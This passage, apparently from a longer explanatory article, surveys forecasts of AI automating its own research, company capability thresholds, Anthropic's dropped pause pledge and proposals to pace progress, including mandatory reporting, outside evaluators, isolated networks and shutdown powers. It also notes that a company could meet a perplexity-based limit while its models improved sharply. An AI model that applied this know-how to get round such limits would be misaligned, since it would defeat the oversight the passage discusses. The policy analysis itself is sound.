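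Forecasts about AI research also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

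In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, which moved some people towards the shorter forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says progress is now several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also considers ways this could be wrong. Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the slower growth in real tasks.

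The very long forecasts look too long, given how much of their research AI companies already hand to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a year of faster progress at one company is little evidence that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, especially since the feedback loop may still be too weak to sustain itself.

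### Company thresholds

AI companies have written down some of the points at which their own models would need stronger safeguards. These are the main thresholds for AI research in the versions of their safety policies from 2025:

| Company | Threshold | What a model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would |
| OpenAI | Critical | Do research better than top scientists, or let the company make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
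| Anthropic | AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher |
| Anthropic | AI R&D-5 | Compress two years of average progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year |
| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1 | Fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost |

OpenAI's Critical threshold for speed is a fivefold acceleration, well above what METR estimated for Anthropic. Anthropic's second threshold is a doubling, which is uncomfortably close to METR's estimate. But METR measured Anthropic against a different period and attributed only part of the acceleration to AI.

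OpenAI seems to have reached its lower threshold for self-improvement, called High, which means that AI is a very useful research assistant but still far from running the research alone. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI classified its Astra 6.2 model as High in November 2026. The post also quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

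A threshold is useful only if the company responds well after crossing it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This has some logic, since a careful company that pauses alone might let a less careful one take the lead, but if every company reasons this way, none of them will pause.

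### Proposals to slow down

In a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, asked governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve and how they divide their research spending. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the official summary of the paper, also proposes a limit on how fast AI capabilities grow, isolated computer networks for AI research, and the ability to shut down dangerous experiments.

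Some of the signatories work at companies that are trying to automate AI research, so it is harder to dismiss the risk as something only outsiders worry about. Their signatures don't make the economics any more certain, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". A letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, supported the same cause. The evaluators would help outsiders see what is happening inside the companies, but they wouldn't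 slow progress by themselves.

Amodei also thinks governments may react too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The risk of delay is one argument for agreeing on rules before anyone needs them.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. That same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

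Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed opposed fixed limits for more technical reasons. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, can miss the danger it is meant to measure, while a vague one, such as "no self-improvement", could cover an ordinary compiler. Limits might also block useful work if they come too early, or come too late to help. Several preferred mandatory reporting, which would let governments adapt as they learned more. Reporting seems the best first step, because it is useful whether or not an explosion is coming. But reports alone aren't enough if progress is already speeding up when they arrive, so somebody also needs the authority to act on them.

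A limit on the speed of AI progress would require an agreed way to measure it. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how the *perplexity* of its models had improved over time, and proposed using it to pace progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, so lower is better. Improvements in perplexity are hard to inflate and easy to compare over time on the same text. But perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came later, from reinforcement learning. A company could keep within a limit on perplexity while its models became much better at AI research.
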